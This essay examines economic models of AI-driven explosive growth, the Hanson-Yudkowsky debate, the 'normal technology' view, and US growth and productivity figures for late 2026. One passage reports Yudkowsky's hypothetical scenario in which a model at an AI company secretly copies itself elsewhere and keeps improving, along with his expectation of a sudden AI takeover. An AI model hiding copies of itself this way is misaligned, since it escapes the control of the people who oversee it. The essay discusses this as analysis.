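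Economists who study explosive growth mostly ask how easily machine work can replace the other inputs to production. Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks, all necessary and equally costly. If AI makes 50 of them free, the total cost only halves, because the other 50 cost as much as before. The same spending then buys only twice as much, however well the AI does its 50 tasks.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if those tasks become 10 times cheaper | Output if they become free |
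|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | unlimited |

When AI does half the tasks in an economy, improving it adds almost nothing after the first tenfold saving. Further improvement is worthwhile only once AI does nearly all of them, so a superintelligence confined to half the economy would produce disappointing economic statistics.

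Output growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks. If AI took 20 years to make half of them free, annual growth would be about 3.5 percentage points higher. If it took four years, output would double in that time, as Christiano's definition requires. Each further doubling would require AI to take over half of the remaining tasks.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2017 paper that a steady pace of automation is compatible with steady growth. In one version of their model, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, and the economy grows at a constant rate. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a larger part of their income on whatever is still expensive, and those things hold back growth. For example, tractors and fertilizer made farmers vastly more productive, and food became a small part of the economy.

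The assumption that every task is necessary may be too strict. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, made this the central question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015. If computers can easily replace labor and other inputs, their share of the economy grows as they get cheaper, and economic growth speeds up without limit. If the other inputs are hard to replace, the computers' share shrinks as they get cheaper.

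Nordhaus listed several signs that an economy was approaching a singularity, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most were absent. Where trends did point toward a singularity, he estimated that they would take about a century to reach it. His tests would be slow to detect a technology that suddenly began to replace labor, because he extended trends from years when computers could do only a small part of what people did.

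Aghion and his colleagues also considered what would happen if machines produced everything. Output would then grow with the number of machines, and machines could build more machines. If such an economy produces a third of the value of its capital each year, reinvests a quarter of that output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear, it grows by about 3 percent a year. If better technology triples what each machine produces, growth rises to 20 percent, and further improvements raise it again. If machines also do the research, output can in theory become infinite at a finite date, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. The same kind of condition determines whether AI software research speeds itself up.

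In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that the loop between population and ideas in Kremer's model had sped up growth for thousands of years. The loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output in about two and a half years. He judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

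In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They took regulation and physical bottlenecks in production more seriously. They concluded that AI able to replace most human labor could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, but that nobody should be highly confident of this.

These models give some support to both sides of the 1998 dispute. Hanson had said that a technology would have to improve almost every form of capital to change the growth rate much, and the bottleneck example shows why. But the models also provide a credible mechanism for explosive growth, which he had complained he could not find. They offer much less support for a transformation within days, because in all of them machines have to build other machines, and none includes anything like the molecular nanotechnology that Yudkowsky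 and Bostrom relied on to make this quick.

### More's argument returns

More's reasons for expecting slow change were mostly about organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, made a similar case after chatbots had become common.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word does not imply that its effects will be small. They expect its largest effects to unfold over decades, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

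Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes four stages that a technology passes through. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Some individuals then use these products to make simple apps, and eventually people and organizations adapt to what the technology can do. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model cannot show whether a product is useful.

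The electrification of factories shows how long the last stage can take. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

More's claim was bolder than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful way to think about AI, whereas More assumed that a superintelligence existed and argued that it would still have to wait for other people to act. The history of electricity only partly supports him. Factory owners had to work out the new layout themselves, and a superintelligence might have designed it much faster, but someone would still have had to pay for the building.

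*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but disputes that this makes AI continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. The criticism is fair, because two technologies can spread equally slowly and do very different things once they have spread. The reply also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, so the two sides may disagree less about speed than their titles suggest.

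Software has been an exception to slow adaptation. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he tried some new agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Programmers can change their tools in a day and see at once whether the code runs, whereas a hospital or an electricity company has more people to persuade and more to lose from a mistake.

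### The economy in late 2026

Little of this was visible in the growth figures by the end of 2026. US output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.4 percent and raised the figure mainly because business investment and consumer spending were higher than it had thought.

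That quarter was strong, but growth varies a great deal from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, gives rates of 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent for the second and 0.2 percent for the fourth. Brown credits the latest rise to AI investment and consumer spending. Building a data center adds to output whether or not its AI later makes anyone more productive.

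Output per hour of work is a better measure of what AI does for the companies that use it. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour at nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1 percent over the previous year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The bureau raised this to 2.4 percent on December 8 in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which also has the longer record.

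| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| US output, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| US output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| US output per hour, since late 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| US output per hour, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| US output per hour, since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| World output in Christiano's slow takeoff | 19% | 4 years |

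Productivity has clearly improved since the 2010s, but it is growing only slightly faster than its average rate since 1947. In manufacturing, where a physical transformation ought to appear early, output per hour fell 0.1 percent over the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that workers received 52.7 percent of business output, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Nordhaus would have counted a falling labor share as a sign of an approaching explosion, although high profits can have other causes.

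People took up AI much faster than that. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with about 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. But these figures include people who use AI only once a week, for something like a recipe, so they show how widely AI has spread but very little about how much work it does.

Mathematics changed faster still. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find and then released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed 167 years earlier. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

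### What the figures can test

Yudkowsky's 1998 forecast was about the rise of a superintelligence, not faster economic growth, so ordinary growth does not refute it. He was more explicit in his 2021 reply to Christiano's essay, where he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulators and cautious institutions would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. An AI might be able to drive a car, for example, but not be allowed on the road. Designing a vaccine faster would also make little difference if trials and approvals took most of the time.

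This reply uses More's argument to support the opposite conclusion. If institutions hold back every AI that needs their cooperation, the first AI to have a large effect will be one that doesn't need it. The world could then go directly from ordinary growth to a transformation.

Ordinary growth is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Suppose his view gave a 90 percent chance of normal growth figures in 2026 and a gradual view gave 50 percent. Normal figures should then raise the odds of his view relative to the gradual one by a factor of 1.8. Each ordinary year gives a little support to a forecast of ordinary years followed by a sudden end, but also to a forecast that nothing unusual will ever happen.

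Normal growth figures are also compatible with a gradual takeoff that has only just begun. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI as a small part of the economy that grows faster than the rest. If AI started at half a percent of output and doubled every year, while the rest grew by 3 percent, it would add half a point to growth in the first year, about one point in the second and 12 in the sixth. Although AI would have advanced at the same pace throughout, people who watched only the growth figures would think it had suddenly taken off.

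The results in mathematics do not refute More either. A proof needs no factory, customers or official permission, and a computer can check it. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* argues that AI would speed up fields like mathematics first because they need so little physical labor, and events in 2026 bear this out. The essay also predicts 300 years of technological growth in a decade, which would require much more than thought. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to measured output, since nobody sells it.

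Those results do count against More's other claim, that going from human-level thinking to something much better might take decades or centuries, because that step was quick in mathematics. His economic argument would be in doubt if AI-run companies began to build and supply their own factories without waiting for anyone, or if growth went far above anything an investment boom could explain. Neither has happened. In *Superintelligence soon*, a commentary on the AI 2040 scenario, Pethokoukis (2026) thought the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one.

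### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stand now

Hanson has become more cautious about when the change will start but still expects it to be enormous. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was a leading example of AI, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He expected that once human-level AI arrived, the world would change more in five years than in the previous three hundred, with the economy doubling every few months or faster.

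His explanation is simpler than the growth trends he relied on in 1998. He estimated that an ordinary factory's output matches its construction cost within months. The economy could double in a few months today if factories could make everything they need, but they can't make people, whose numbers take decades to double. Human-level AI would remove that limit. This develops his earlier suggestion that growth depended on how fast the labor force could grow, and it fits the models of Aghion and Davidson well.

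In 1998 Robin Hanson thought the next growth mode might start within about 50 years, and his later revisions pointed to a doubling time of about two weeks. He has since postponed the start by about a century and made the growth several times slower, but he still expects the whole economy to speed up together. The change he now expects would also leave time to prepare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

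Hanson gave two reasons for the late date. Impressive AI demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950 without leading to human-level AI, and AI's share of what the world pays for work was tiny and rising slowly. The first reason looks much weaker after AI's results in mathematics in 2026. The second depends heavily on how fast the share grows. A share of 0.1 percent would take about a century to reach 100 percent if it doubled every ten years, but only about ten years if it doubled every year. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu rejected this kind of extrapolation. They preferred to ask how many major abilities AI still lacked and how quickly it had gained the earlier ones.

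Yudkowsky has changed his account of how AI would become superintelligent. In 1998 he expected programmers to write a seed AI that might transcend in a fraction of a second. By 2021 he accepted that training on huge amounts of data had opened another route to some abilities, and that progress along it might be somewhat smoother. That year he sketched a scenario in which a model at an AI company helps with a dozen experiments, its successor improves the next version, and the staff respond by giving it ten times the computing power. It then hides a copy of itself elsewhere and goes on improving. Those steps would presumably take weeks or months. He warned that this was only one possibility and that his argument didn't depend on it.

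Yudkowsky still expects the end to come suddenly. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, found that roughly the first two thirds of the book told the same basic story his circle had told between 2005 and 2008. He had already answered the objection that weaker systems would give warning, telling Christiano that there was a nuclear pile in Chicago that could almost sustain a reaction, and that it existed one hour before the one that could.
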